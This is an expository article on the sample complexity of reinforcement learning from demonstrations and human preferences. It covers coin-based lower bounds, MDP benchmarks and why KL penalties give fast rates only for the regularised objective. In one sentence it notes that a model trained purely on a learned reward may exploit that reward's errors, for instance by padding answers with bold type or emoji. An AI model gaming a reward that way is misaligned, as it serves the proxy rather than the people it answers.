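# Sample complexity of learning from human preferences and demonstrations

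## What counts as a sample, and when is a bound tight?

Sample complexity is the number of data points a learner needs to reach a chosen error ε with high probability. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trying actions and collecting rewards, it measures how much experience or human effort the program needs before its behaviour is within ε of the best possible. An upper bound is a number of samples that some algorithm never exceeds, and a lower bound is a number below which every algorithm fails on some problem. A bound is tight when the two agree up to constant and logarithmic factors in a stated range of parameters. Better algorithms can then reduce the number of samples needed on the hardest problems only by such factors.

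Much of the current interest comes from language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, which has three steps that each use a different kind of data. Developers first fit the model to answers written by people. They then fit a reward function to people's comparisons of pairs of the model's answers. Finally, they optimise the model for that reward while penalising it for drifting from where it started. The last two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

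### Demonstrations, comparisons and episodes

Suppose an assistant helps customers whose home internet has failed. Each conversation lasts six turns, and on each turn it is in one of seven states: nothing known yet, fault traced to the router, fault traced to the line, fault traced to the account, fix under way, connection working, or customer gone. The assistant has three possible replies: ask a question, propose a fix, or hand over to a technician. The reward is 1 for each turn on which the connection works and 0 for every other turn, so the total reward for a conversation is between 0 and 6.

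A demonstration is a transcript of an experienced support worker handling one conversation. It contains six state-reply pairs and usually no rewards, so it records what the expert did but not how much worse the alternatives would have been. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to use this data, fits a policy to it by supervised learning.

A comparison is a human's judgment of which of two outcomes is better. The label is one bit, whether the outcomes are single replies or whole conversations. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts change. The annotator preferred the second answer. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

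In an episode of interaction, the assistant holds a whole conversation and observes the states and rewards that follow from its own replies. An episode contains six transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. "Ten thousand samples" could therefore mean ten thousand clicks by annotators or sixty thousand turns of live conversation.

### The model behind the bounds

Nearly all the theory treats such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has S states and A actions, and each state-action pair has a reward and a probability of leading to each next state. Here S = 7 and A = 3, so there are K = 21 state-action pairs. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected total reward from following it. The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode, here 6. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny,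 Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents both this finite-horizon version and a discounted one, in which the process never ends and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. The effective horizon is then H = 1/(1−γ), so γ = 5/6 corresponds to six steps.

Regularised problems add a reference policy, the fixed policy from which the learner pays for departing. The price depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

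KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

It is zero only when the two are equal, and it is not symmetric. Suppose that in some state the reference policy asks a question with probability 0.4, proposes a fix with probability 0.4 and hands over with probability 0.2, while the trained policy has moved to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The divergence of the trained policy from the reference is 0.35; the other way round it is 0.42. The objective, as Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, writes it for the discounted case, is the expected value of

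Σₜ γᵗ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ) ) ],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.2, the shift above costs 0.07 of reward on each turn spent in that state. Regularised best-policy identification means finding a policy within ε of the best value of this sum.

Learning from comparisons requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one outcome to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards, 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)). A reward gap of 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing the higher-reward outcome, and a gap of 0.1 gives 52.5 per cent. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

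Sample complexity also depends on how the learner gets its data. With a generative model, the learner can choose any state and action and draw a next state, as with a simulator that can start in the middle of any conversation. Online exploration allows only whole episodes from the start state, so the learner must reach a rare state before it can learn anything there. Offline data is a fixed dataset, such as last year's call logs, to which the learner cannot add. A generative model can simulate an online episode of length H with H draws, so an online guarantee of N episodes becomes a guarantee of NH transitions in the generative setting, but the reverse conversion fails in general.

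### Telling two coins apart

Most lower bounds in the field rest on one short argument, which can be illustrated with a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. The argument gives a lower bound on the number of tosses needed to tell which, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either case.

For any decision rule, let E be the set of toss sequences on which the rule outputs "heads-heavy". If the rule works, E has probability at least 0.95 under the first coin and at most 0.05 under the second, a difference of at least 0.9. By Pinsker's inequality, twice the square of this difference is at most the KL divergence between the two distributions over toss sequences. For n independent tosses, that divergence is n times the one-toss divergence, which equals 2ε ln((1+2ε)/(1−2ε)), or about 8ε² when ε is small. At ε = 0.1 the one-toss divergence is 0.0811, so 2 × 0.81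 ≤ 0.0811 n, and n must be at least 20.

The upper bound comes from tossing the coin n times and choosing the majority outcome. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error probability is at most e^(−2nε²), which falls to 5 per cent at n = 150 when ε = 0.1. By a normal approximation, majority voting needs only about 65 tosses to reach the same error rate.

| ε | No rule succeeds with fewer than | Majority vote needs about | Hoeffding's inequality guarantees success at |
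|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 65 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 81 | 268 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 2,025 | 6,760 | 14,979 |

Each column roughly quadruples when ε halves, which is the slow rate, 1/ε². This rate is tight, even though the proved lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of seven. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) proves a lower bound with the same rate for telling a fair coin from one with heads probability (1+ε)/2. Any rule that is right 99 per cent of the time needs more than 1/(4ε²) tosses. Slivkins notes that the strength of the method is that it covers all decision rules at once.

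Refinements of the argument explain two features of the bounds below. The first is that a learner may stop early when the evidence is clear. *Flickering Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) contains a version that covers this, and it requires 33 tosses on average for ε = 0.1 and 5 per cent error. The second is the factor log(1/δ) in most theorems, where δ is the permitted error. Pinsker's inequality is weak when δ is tiny, and at ε = 0.1 it never gives a lower bound above 25 tosses. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies to human preference labels, gives a bound that grows like ln(1/δ). At the same ε, that bound is 153 tosses for an error of one in a million.

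A person's choice between two nearly equal replies is like a flip of a nearly fair coin. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same steps to such labels and derives a sample requirement of order one over the squared reward gap.

*Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) gives a general answer for any two known distributions in terms of the Hellinger divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. The learner's advantage is the difference between its chances of giving a particular answer under the two distributions. For advantages of at least 1/3, the upper and lower bounds agree up to constants. For a smaller advantage a, the lower bound has a² where the upper bound has a, so the bounds are not tight in that range, even for this elementary problem.

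### The benchmarks without a penalty

In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) use the coin to derive a lower bound for online learning. In their hard problems, the learner starts in a waiting state, where it may stay for some number of steps. When it leaves, it moves down a branching tree to one of many end states and picks an action there. The action leads to either a bad state, which gives no reward, or a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step from a fixed step of the episode onwards. Rewards start late enough that waiting doesn't reduce the learner's total. Each outcome has probability 1/2, except that one action, taken in one end state at one particular step, reaches the good state with a slightly higher probability.

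The good state gives reward for roughly H steps, so an error of ε in value corresponds to a coin bias of order ε/H, and detecting such a bias takes about H²/ε² tosses. There are on the order of HSA coins, one for every combination of step, end state and action, and each episode tosses exactly one of them. Multiplying the number of coins by the tosses needed for each gives a rate of order H³SA/ε² episodes.

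Under the theorem, when ε ≤ H/24, H ≥ 4 and δ ≤ 1/16, some problem requires on average at least H³SA·ln(1/δ)/(3456 ε²) episodes. The internet assistant's dimensions meet these conditions. At ε = 0.1, an error of a tenth of a turn's reward, the rate H³SA/ε² is 453,600, while the full bound with δ = 0.05 is 393 episodes. Both numbers are correct readings of the theorem. The rate shows how the required number of episodes grows when the task gets longer or the target stricter, but it is a poor estimate of how many any one task needs.

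Domingues and colleagues cite an algorithm, BPI-UCBVI, as matching their lower bound. Until October 2026, matches of this kind always ignored logarithmic factors. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) studies regret, the total reward lost over T episodes compared with always playing the best policy. The lower bound on regret is of order √(H³SAT), and every earlier algorithm exceeded it by some power of log T. The standard design adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, large enough that the estimates almost certainly never fall below the truth in any episode. Guaranteeing this for all episodes requires a fixed logarithm in the bonus. Zamir and colleagues let the logarithm shrink as visits accumulate, accept that some estimates will be too low, and bound the regret this adds. Their expected regret is of order √(H³SAT) plus a term that grows only like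 (log T)².

The gain is bigger than it may sound because the regret bound of the well-known algorithm UCBVI has a full factor of log T, about 14 at a million episodes. Converting regret into the number of episodes needed for a given average error squares that factor to about 190. For best-policy identification, Zamir and colleagues match the lower bound up to constants, but only when ε is at most 1/(S·log²(eHSA)) and δ is not exponentially small. For the internet assistant, the first condition requires ε to be at most about 0.0042, on a scale that runs to 6. For larger ε, their guarantee has additional terms that can dominate.

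With a generative model, the benchmark for discounted problems is KH³/ε² transitions. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) proved the lower bound with pairs of almost identical MDPs. In the hard case, the process loops in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and leaves it with probability about 1/H. Shifting the chance of staying by Δ changes the value by about H²Δ. Because exits are rare, they have little variance, and detecting the shift takes only about 1/(HΔ²) draws. Setting H²Δ = ε gives about H³/ε² draws for each of the K state-action pairs.

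*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) showed that a simple method attains this rate up to logarithmic factors. The method samples the same number of next states for every state-action pair, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, adds a tiny random perturbation to the rewards and solves the resulting MDP. Earlier proofs of the same rate required a total sample of KH² or more. Li and colleagues lowered the threshold to about KH, below which no method can do better than guessing, so their result covers every meaningful value of ε.

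### Why two true bounds can seem to conflict

The table gives the rates for the internet assistant at ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms. "Step-dependent" means that the same reply in the same state may have different consequences on turn two and turn five.

| Access | Transitions | Unit | Rate | H = 6, S = 7, A = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | step-dependent | episodes | H³SA/ε² | 453,600 |
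| Online | the same at every step | episodes | H²SA/ε² | 75,600 |
| Generative model | step-dependent | transitions | H⁴SA/ε² | 2,721,600 |
| Generative model | discounted, the same at every step | transitions | KH³/ε² | 453,600 |

The first and last rows show the same formula and number, but the first counts conversations and the last counts turns, so they differ by a factor of six. They also concern different problems, so comparing them doesn't show whether exploration requires more samples. The fair comparison is between the first row and the third, since 453,600 episodes of six turns are 2,721,600 transitions. Once the units are converted, this comparison shows that exploration doesn't increase the leading term for step-dependent problems without a penalty.

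An extra factor of H in a bound usually comes from step-dependence. If the consequences of an action change from step to step, a learner can include the step number in the state, which replaces S with HS. A bound proportional to S then gains a factor of H, and a bound proportional to S² gains H². *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) applies the H² correction when it brings older discounted results with S² into the episodic setting.

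Reward normalisation can remove the horizon from a bound. The rates above assume a reward between 0 and 1 on each step, so the total can reach H. Some papers assume instead that the total never exceeds 1. Dividing every reward by H also divides the error by H, so H²SA/ε² becomes SA/ε². *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the second convention, with transitions that are the same at every step, and obtains an upper bound in episodes that does not depend on H. This bound is consistent with the lower bounds here, but it is not a practical guarantee because it contains the factor (S+1) raised to the power 24(S+1), which is 2 to the power 576 for seven states.

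Upper and lower bounds can also differ in the sense in which the error is small. An upper bound typically holds with probability 1 − δ, while a lower bound may concern the expected error, as in Liu's pair of bounds for the regularised problem. Suppose the assistant's error is at most 0.1 with probability 95 per cent. In the remaining cases it could be as large as 6, so the expected error could reach 0.4. Reducing the contribution of the bad cases to 0.1 requires δ of about 0.017, which takes few extra samples because the bound depends on δ only through a logarithm. Conversely, if the expected error is 0.1, Markov's inequality implies only that the error exceeds 1 at most a tenth of the time. To get a high-probability bound, Zamir and colleagues apply this inequality, repeat the whole procedure about log(1/δ) times, evaluate the resulting policies and keep the best. Such conversions change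 the bounds by constant and logarithmic factors, so they seldom explain a disagreement over powers of H or ε.

Guarantees also differ in which starting states they cover. Li and colleagues guarantee a policy that is good from every state, whereas online results usually guarantee only that the policy is good on average over the states where episodes begin.

Finally, bounds can differ because their objectives differ. Tiapkin and colleagues obtain a sample complexity that grows as 1/(βε) for problems with an entropy or KL penalty, whereas the lower bound for problems without one is of order 1/ε². These results are compatible because the penalised learner has a different target policy and loses less from small deviations from it.

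## Why does a KL penalty reduce the samples needed?

With a KL penalty, the best policy has an explicit formula, and the saving in samples follows from its shape. Take a single turn of the internet assistant's conversation, so that there is one state and each reply a has an expected reward r(a). Theorists call such a one-step problem a bandit and its actions arms. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference is

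π*(a) = π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(a) · e^(r(a)/β).

The best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reply's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that asking a question, proposing a fix and handing over have rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, that the reference policy chooses them with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and that the KL penalty has weight β = 0.2. The best policy then chooses them with probabilities 0.697, 0.256 and 0.047. A smaller β would shift more probability to asking a question, and a larger one would keep the policy closer to the reference.

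### A small error costs its square

Taking logarithms in the formula gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z. Substitute this for the reward in the objective of any policy π, and the reference policy cancels. What remains is β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The best possible value is therefore β ln Z, and every other policy falls short of it by exactly

loss(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

For example, the policy with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets slightly more reward than π*, 0.44 against 0.43, but incurs a larger penalty. Its regularised value is 0.371, against 0.389 for π*. The difference of 0.018 is 0.2 times its divergence from π*, which is 0.092. Liu credits the identity to papers from 2017 and 2020 and also applies it to problems with many steps, where the loss is β times the discounted sum of the divergences in the states that the learner's own policy visits.

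A learner has only estimates of the rewards, and the natural approach is to use them in the formula as if they were true. Suppose two replies are equally good and the reference policy chooses each half the time, but the estimates put the first reply ahead by δ. The best policy is an even split, but the learner chooses the first reply with probability 1/(1 + e^(−δ/β)), or about 1/2 + δ/(4β). If a policy chooses the first reply with probability 1/2 + x, its divergence from an even split is about 2x², so the learner's loss is about β · 2 · (δ/(4β))² = δ²/(8β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the learner chooses the first reply about 55 per cent of the time and loses about 0.0005.

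Without a penalty, the learner would choose whichever reply had the higher estimate. If the two replies are equally good, it loses nothing. But if one is better by just under 0.02, an error of 0.02 can reverse their order and cause a loss of nearly 0.02, forty times the loss with the penalty. This happens because the unpenalised optimum puts all its probability on one reply, so a tiny change in the estimates can move all of it to the other. The penalised policy shifts only a little from the maximum of a smooth objective, where the slope is zero, so the loss is small.

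No problem with the same estimation error has a larger loss than the one with two equal replies. Let D be the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the estimated rewards. The loss is at most D²/(8β) for any number of actions and any reference policy, by Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the average of an exponential. Liu uses this lemma to show that a strong enough penalty makes data unnecessary. In the one-step case, a learner that estimates every reward as zero plays the reference policy. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1/(8β), which is 0.0625 for β = 2.

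Tiapkin and colleagues, who were the first to get a 1/ε rate from regularisation, relied on the same curvature. They treat the best achievable value as a function of the estimated action values. This function is smooth and its gradient is the penalised policy, so the first-order effect of an error cancels. With an entropy penalty of strength 1, the remaining effect at each step is at most half the square of the largest error.

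With the KL penalty, the loss is bounded by a multiple of the squared error in the estimated reward gap, which changes the number of samples needed. Suppose each observed reward has noise of variance 1, and the learner averages n observations of each of two actions. The estimated gap then has a mean squared error of 2/n, so the expected loss is at most 1/(4βn), and n = 1/(4βε) is enough to bring it down to ε. Without a penalty, a learner that plays the action with the higher average has an expected loss of up to 0.24/√n, so it needs n to be about 0.058/ε² to guarantee the same loss.

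| Target error ε | Samples per action with a penalty, β = 0.1 | Samples per action without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 625 | 3,600 |
| 0.002 | 1,250 | 14,400 |
| 0.001 | 2,500 | 57,800 |

Halving the error doubles the numbers in the second column and quadruples those in the third. But the columns measure different losses, and the main objection to the fast rate is based on that difference.

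### Two regimes that meet near ε = β

The coin argument shows that no method can improve on this rate using the same data. Suppose there are two possible worlds, one in which the first reply is better by Δ and one in which the second is. The reference policy again chooses each reply half the time. Liu proves from the identity that, whatever probability the learner gives to the first reply, its losses in the two worlds add up to at least 2β ln cosh(Δ/(2β)). The sum is smallest when the learner chooses each reply half the time. If the learner cannot tell the two worlds apart from the data, its average loss over them is therefore at least β ln cosh(Δ/(2β)).

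| True gap Δ | Average loss with a penalty, β = 0.1 | Average loss without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.181 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.431 | 0.5 |

The function ln cosh v is close to v²/2 when v is small and to v − 0.69 when v is large. So for gaps well below β, the loss is about Δ²/(8β), the same expression as in the upper bound. For gaps well above β, the loss grows linearly, as it does without a penalty, because the rewards outweigh the penalty and the best policy almost always picks one action.

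With n observations per action, no rule can reliably detect a gap smaller than order 1/√n. Putting Δ = 1/√n into the loss gives a lower bound of order 1/(βn) or 1/√n, whichever is smaller. The upper bound has the same two parts, since an error of D in the rewards never costs more than D. Solving for n gives a sample complexity per action of order

1/(ε · max{ε, β}).

The number of samples needed scales as 1/(βε), the fast rate, when the target error ε is below the penalty coefficient β, and as 1/ε², the slow rate, when ε is above β. With β = 0.1, the penalty doesn't reduce the samples needed to reach an error of 0.2, and it starts to help only when the target error is below about 0.1.

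Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved an earlier lower bound of this form in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. They let the best reply depend on a prompt and found fast rates for both comparisons and numerical rewards. The effect also holds when the divergence is measured in the other direction, from the reference to the learner. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. With recorded data they again obtained a 1/ε rate, but the slow rate returned when the penalty was weak.

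### Regret with many arms

So far the learner has had equal data on every action. A learner that collects its own data has to decide which actions, or arms, to try, and every poor choice it makes while learning adds to its loss. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the regret, which is the total regularised loss over all T rounds. K is the number of arms, and mean rewards lie between 0 and 1.

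The KL-UCB algorithm keeps an average reward for each arm and adds a bonus that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of times it has played that arm. Each round, it puts these optimistic estimates into the formula for π* and draws an arm from the resulting policy. Because the estimates are almost certainly too high, the loss in each round is at most 1/β times their average squared error, with each arm weighted by how likely the algorithm is to play it. Errors on arms that it rarely plays therefore add little to the loss.

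Squaring the bonus turns 1/√m into 1/m, where m is the number of earlier plays of the arm. The errors for one arm then add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows as log T. Without the square, they add up like 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + …, which grows as √T. Summing over arms gives the two upper bounds.

| Penalty | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, β ≥ √(K/T) | (K/β) log²T | (K/β) log(β²T/K) |
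| Weak, β ≤ √(K/T) | √(KT log T) | √(KT), up to a factor of log K |

The table omits constants and the upper bounds' logarithmic dependence on K and the permitted failure probability. For fixed K and β, the lower bound in the first row grows as (K/β) log T. At the boundary between the rows, regret of order √(KT) averages √(K/T) per round, which equals β, so this is the same meeting point, ε = β, as before.

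To prove the lower bound with a strong penalty, Ji and colleagues make half the arms uncertain at once, each a little better or worse than average, so that the losses from many small mistakes add up. Using two worlds that differ in only one or two arms would give a lower bound of order 1/β, with no K, because the penalty keeps any good policy near the reference, here uniform. Those arms would then get only about 1/K of the probability each, and mistakes about them would add little loss. After t rounds the hardest gap has size about √(K/t), and the unavoidable loss in that round is of order K/(βt). Summing this loss over rounds would give the logarithm, but the hardest gap shrinks with t while the rewards in any one problem are fixed. Ji and colleagues therefore draw the rewards uniformly from an interval, which contains pairs of worlds at every relevant distance. The same proof shows that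 finding one policy with error ε takes order K/(βε) rounds.

Under a strong penalty, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of log T. The upper bound has two logarithms. One comes from the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … and also appears in the lower bound. The other comes from making the bonus large enough to hold in all T rounds at once, which Ji and colleagues conjecture is the main source of the gap. For bandits without a penalty, the MOSS algorithm (Audibert and Bubeck, 2009) attains regret of order √(KT) with no extra logarithm. Ji and colleagues suggest that bounding the expected regret of such an algorithm under a penalty could close the gap, but leave this to future work.

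The extra logarithm in the fast upper bound can cancel the whole benefit at realistic sizes. With ten arms, β = 0.1 and a million rounds, the fast bound ignoring constants is 100 × 13.8², or about 19,100, while the slow one, which holds for every β, is about 11,800. The fast bound becomes smaller only after roughly 3.4 million rounds. The lower bound, again ignoring constants, is about 690, so the true growth could be far slower than either upper bound. The constants are also loose, and including the one from the proof reduces the lower bound to less than 0.01.

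Simulations give a better idea of what happens at such sizes. Ji and colleagues ran KL-UCB on four arms for a million rounds with several values of β, searching for the reward gap that caused the most regret for each value. Without a penalty, this worst-case regret grew as √T after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, its growth slowed as the rounds went on, and slowed more for larger β.

### The fast rate is for the penalised objective

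All of these guarantees measure loss against π*, the best policy after the penalty. The policy that maximises reward alone is different, and more data doesn't bring π* any closer to it. In the earlier example of two replies with a true gap of 0.02 and β = 0.1, π* plays the worse reply 45 per cent of the time even when the rewards are known exactly. This loses 0.009 of reward per round on average, although the regularised loss of π* is zero. Ji and colleagues therefore warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may do poorly on ordinary regret.

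We can bound the reward lost to the penalty by comparing π* with the policy that always plays the highest-reward action. That policy has a penalty of β ln(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of that action. Since π* does at least as well on the regularised objective, its reward is at most β ln(1/p) below the maximum. With a uniform reference over A actions, this bound is β ln A, and over H steps it is βH ln A. To guarantee an error of ε in ordinary reward this way, the learner has to set β to about ε/(H log A). Substituting this into 1/(βε) gives H log A/ε², which is the slower 1/ε² rate again.

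In the earlier table's example, with two actions and a uniform reference, π* can lose as much as 0.28β in reward. Keeping this loss below 0.001 requires β of at most about 0.0036. At that β, the formula 1/(4βε) gives about 70,000 observations per action for a regularised error of 0.001, instead of 2,500. This is more than the 57,800 needed without any penalty.

When there are many steps, solving an unregularised problem by adding a penalty can take far more episodes than solving it directly. Tiapkin and colleagues calculate that applying their fast algorithm to an unregularised problem would take order H⁹S⁴A/ε² episodes, compared with the standard benchmark of H³SA/ε². Imitation has the same limitation. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) obtains a 1/ε rate in the number of demonstrations when the penalties are fixed, but notes that this rate does not automatically carry over to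 the gap measured without them.

A penalty can still help when the only goal is to maximise reward, but by a different mechanism. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Kozuno, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies an algorithm that penalises each new policy for moving away from the previous one, rather than from a fixed reference. Each policy therefore depends on a weighted sum of all past value estimates, whose sampling errors partly cancel. An additional entropy penalty makes the algorithm converge in fewer updates, which leaves more samples for each update. The analysis shrinks both penalties towards zero while holding their ratio fixed, so they do not bias the final policy.

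With the penalty, the algorithm needs H³SA/ε² transitions, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is at most 1/√H. This matches the lower bound of Azar, Munos and Kappen. Q-learning, the standard simple method that also avoids building a model of the transitions, needs H⁴SA/ε². The penalty therefore removes a factor of H, but it can't improve the 1/ε² dependence because the lower bound for the unregularised problem applies to every algorithm, including those that use a penalty internally.

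Even with β fixed, the fast rate applies to the reward and penalty combined, not to the reward alone. Suppose β = 0.1 and the true gap between two replies is 0.2, but the learner estimates it as 0.18. It then chooses the better reply 85.8 per cent of the time instead of 88.1 per cent. Its reward falls by 0.0045, but its penalty also falls by 0.0043, so the regularised loss is only 0.0002. The loss in reward alone is about twenty times as large, and it shrinks at the slow rate as data accumulates.

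Whether the objection matters in practice depends on why the penalty is there. If β is only a means of reaching the highest reward, it has to shrink along with ε, and the penalty no longer reduces the samples needed. In RLHF, developers usually have a reason to keep the penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues point out that human feedback covers a tiny fraction of possible conversations, so a model trained purely for the learned reward may exploit errors in that reward, for instance by filling answers with bold type or emoji. A developer who keeps β fixed for that reason wants π* itself, and the fast rate applies to learning π*.

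## How many samples does regularised best-policy identification need?

With a generative model, Liu settled this question in November 2026, up to logarithmic factors and apart from a range of very strong penalties. In a discounted MDP with K state-action pairs, finding a policy within ε of the best regularised value takes on the order of

KH³ / (ε · max{ε, β})

transitions. When ε is above β, this is the benchmark without a penalty, KH³/ε². When ε is below β, it is KH³/(βε), so the penalty gives the fast rate and the dependence on the horizon stays the same.

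The upper bound comes from sampling every state-action pair equally and planning with the observed transition frequencies, the same simple approach that Li and colleagues used without a penalty. The rewards are known in advance, so the data are needed only to learn the transitions. The guarantee covers every starting state and every reference policy, even one that gives some actions a tiny probability. The lower bound applies to all algorithms, including those that choose each query based on earlier results.

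Suppose there are 40 state-action pairs, the effective horizon is 20, β is 1 and the target error is 0.01. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the rate is 3.2 × 10⁷ transitions with a penalty, compared with 3.2 × 10⁹ without one. Earlier guarantees did not establish this reduction. Liu reports that Lan (2023) and Jia and Lan (2026) reached KH⁵/(βε) with mirror descent, which improves a policy in small steps and penalises each step for its size. Jia and Lan also proved KH³/ε² for a broad class of penalties. The best guarantee before Liu's was therefore the smaller of the two, which in this example is KH³/ε².

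| Result | Rate in transitions | K = 40, H = 20, β = 1, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | KH³/ε² | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| Mirror descent (Lan; Jia and Lan) | KH⁵/(βε) | 1.28 × 10¹⁰ |
| Adding up the worst error at each step | KH⁴/(βε) | 6.4 × 10⁸ |
| Liu | KH³/(βε) | 3.2 × 10⁷ |

These figures show only how the rates scale. Liu's upper bound on the error has a constant of about 190,000, and the lower bound on the number of transitions has a constant of 0.00000008.

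### How the proof saves a factor of H

The third row of the table comes from extending the one-step analysis in the obvious way. Let f(s, a) be the error in the estimated value of action a in state s. An error that is the same for every action in a state doesn't change the policy there, so only differences between actions matter. When the errors are small, the loss in a state is about 1/(2β) times the variance of f across the actions the learner might take. The total loss is the sum of these terms along the learner's own trajectory. With N draws per pair, each estimated action value is off by at most about √(H³/N), so each variance is at most about H³/N. Over H steps, the loss is at most of order H⁴/(βN).

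This sum is too pessimistic because the errors at successive steps are related. The error in an action's value comes partly from misjudging where the action leads next and partly from misjudging what happens after that. A single misjudged transition therefore affects the values of all the earlier actions that lead to it, and the sum counts it again at each of those steps.

Liu avoids this repeated counting with a martingale identity, which can be understood through a running forecast of the total misjudgment along one trajectory. The forecast changes twice per step, once when the learner draws an action and once when the environment draws the next state. Each change has mean zero given everything so far, so changes at different times are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the total. The variance of f across actions is the variance of the change at the action draw.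 Summed over all steps, these variances cannot exceed the mean square of the total misjudgment, up to smaller terms from the penalty.

Forecasting the sum of ten dice works the same way. Each roll changes the forecast by an amount with variance 2.9, and the ten variances add up to 29, the variance of the sum. Bounding the variance of each change by 29 would give a total of 290.

The remaining step is to bound the total misjudgment. At each pair, the squared misjudgment is about 1/N times the variance of the next state's value. By the same forecasting argument, those variances add up along a trajectory to order H² at most, because the total reward lies between 0 and H. The square of a sum of H terms is at most H times the sum of their squares, so the mean square of the total misjudgment is of order H · H²/N. Dividing by β gives a loss of order H³/(βN).

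### Loops make the bound tight

The last factor of H in that argument is necessary if a trajectory can return to the same pair many times. The learner's estimate for the pair is wrong in the same direction on every visit, so the errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

Liu's lower bound uses this effect. The learner chooses once between two loops like the one in the hard case of Azar, Munos and Kappen, one of which lasts slightly longer. With N draws from each, the learner cannot reliably detect a gap in value smaller than order √(H³/N). Putting this gap into the one-step loss β ln cosh(gap/(2β)) gives an unavoidable loss of H³/(βN) or √(H³/N), whichever is smaller. These are the two parts of the upper bound. To get the factor K, Liu places many copies of the choice side by side and starts each trajectory at a random one.

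The two bounds match when ε is below about min{H, H²/β}. This leaves a gap when the penalty coefficient β exceeds H, the greatest possible total reward. The values of the two loops differ by at most order H, so under such a penalty the wrong choice loses at most order H²/β, and the example gives no lower bound for larger errors. The reference policy is itself within H³/(8β) of the best value, so allowing an error at least that large removes the need for data. With H = 20 and β = 100, the lower bound covers errors up to about 4, ignoring constants, and the reference policy guarantees an error of at most 10. For errors in between, Liu's method still needs about KH transitions, and nobody has shown whether that many are necessary. Liu suggests that closing the gap will take a different hard example or a proof that works with fewer initial samples.

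### Most problems are easier than the worst case

Liu's simulations show both rates at moderate sample sizes. In the two-loop problem with H = 40, the error fell as N^(−0.53) where the predicted rate is N^(−1/2), and as N^(−1.01) where the predicted rate is N^(−1). In the fast regime, the error multiplied by βN grew as H^3.02 for horizons between 20 and 320, which rules out H^4 as the true growth for this example.

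The simulations also give realistic constants. For the two-loop problem with H = 20 and β = 1, the error is about 178/N for large N, so an error of 0.01 takes about 18,000 draws per pair, whereas the formula H³/(βε) gives 800,000. Random problems are far easier. One had 10 states, 4 actions, an effective horizon of 20 and β = 0.5, and its error was about 12.9 divided by the total number of transitions. Extrapolating to an error of 0.01 gives about 1,300 transitions, whereas KH³/(βε) gives 64 million. The extrapolation is rough because Liu measured this error with 4 million transitions.

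Some pairs matter much more than others, so a learner can do better than sample them all equally. Liu derives a weight for each pair from how uncertain the value of the next state is and how strongly an error there affects the final policy. The best allocation draws from each pair in proportion to the square root of its weight. In the two-loop problem, only two of the five pairs have random outcomes, so equal sampling wastes three fifths of the draws. The weighted allocation reduced the error there by a factor of 2.57, close to the predicted 2.5, and by factors of 1.52 and 2.23 in two random problems. However, the weights depend on the transitions the learner is trying to estimate. Liu proposes estimating them from a pilot sample but has not analysed that procedure.

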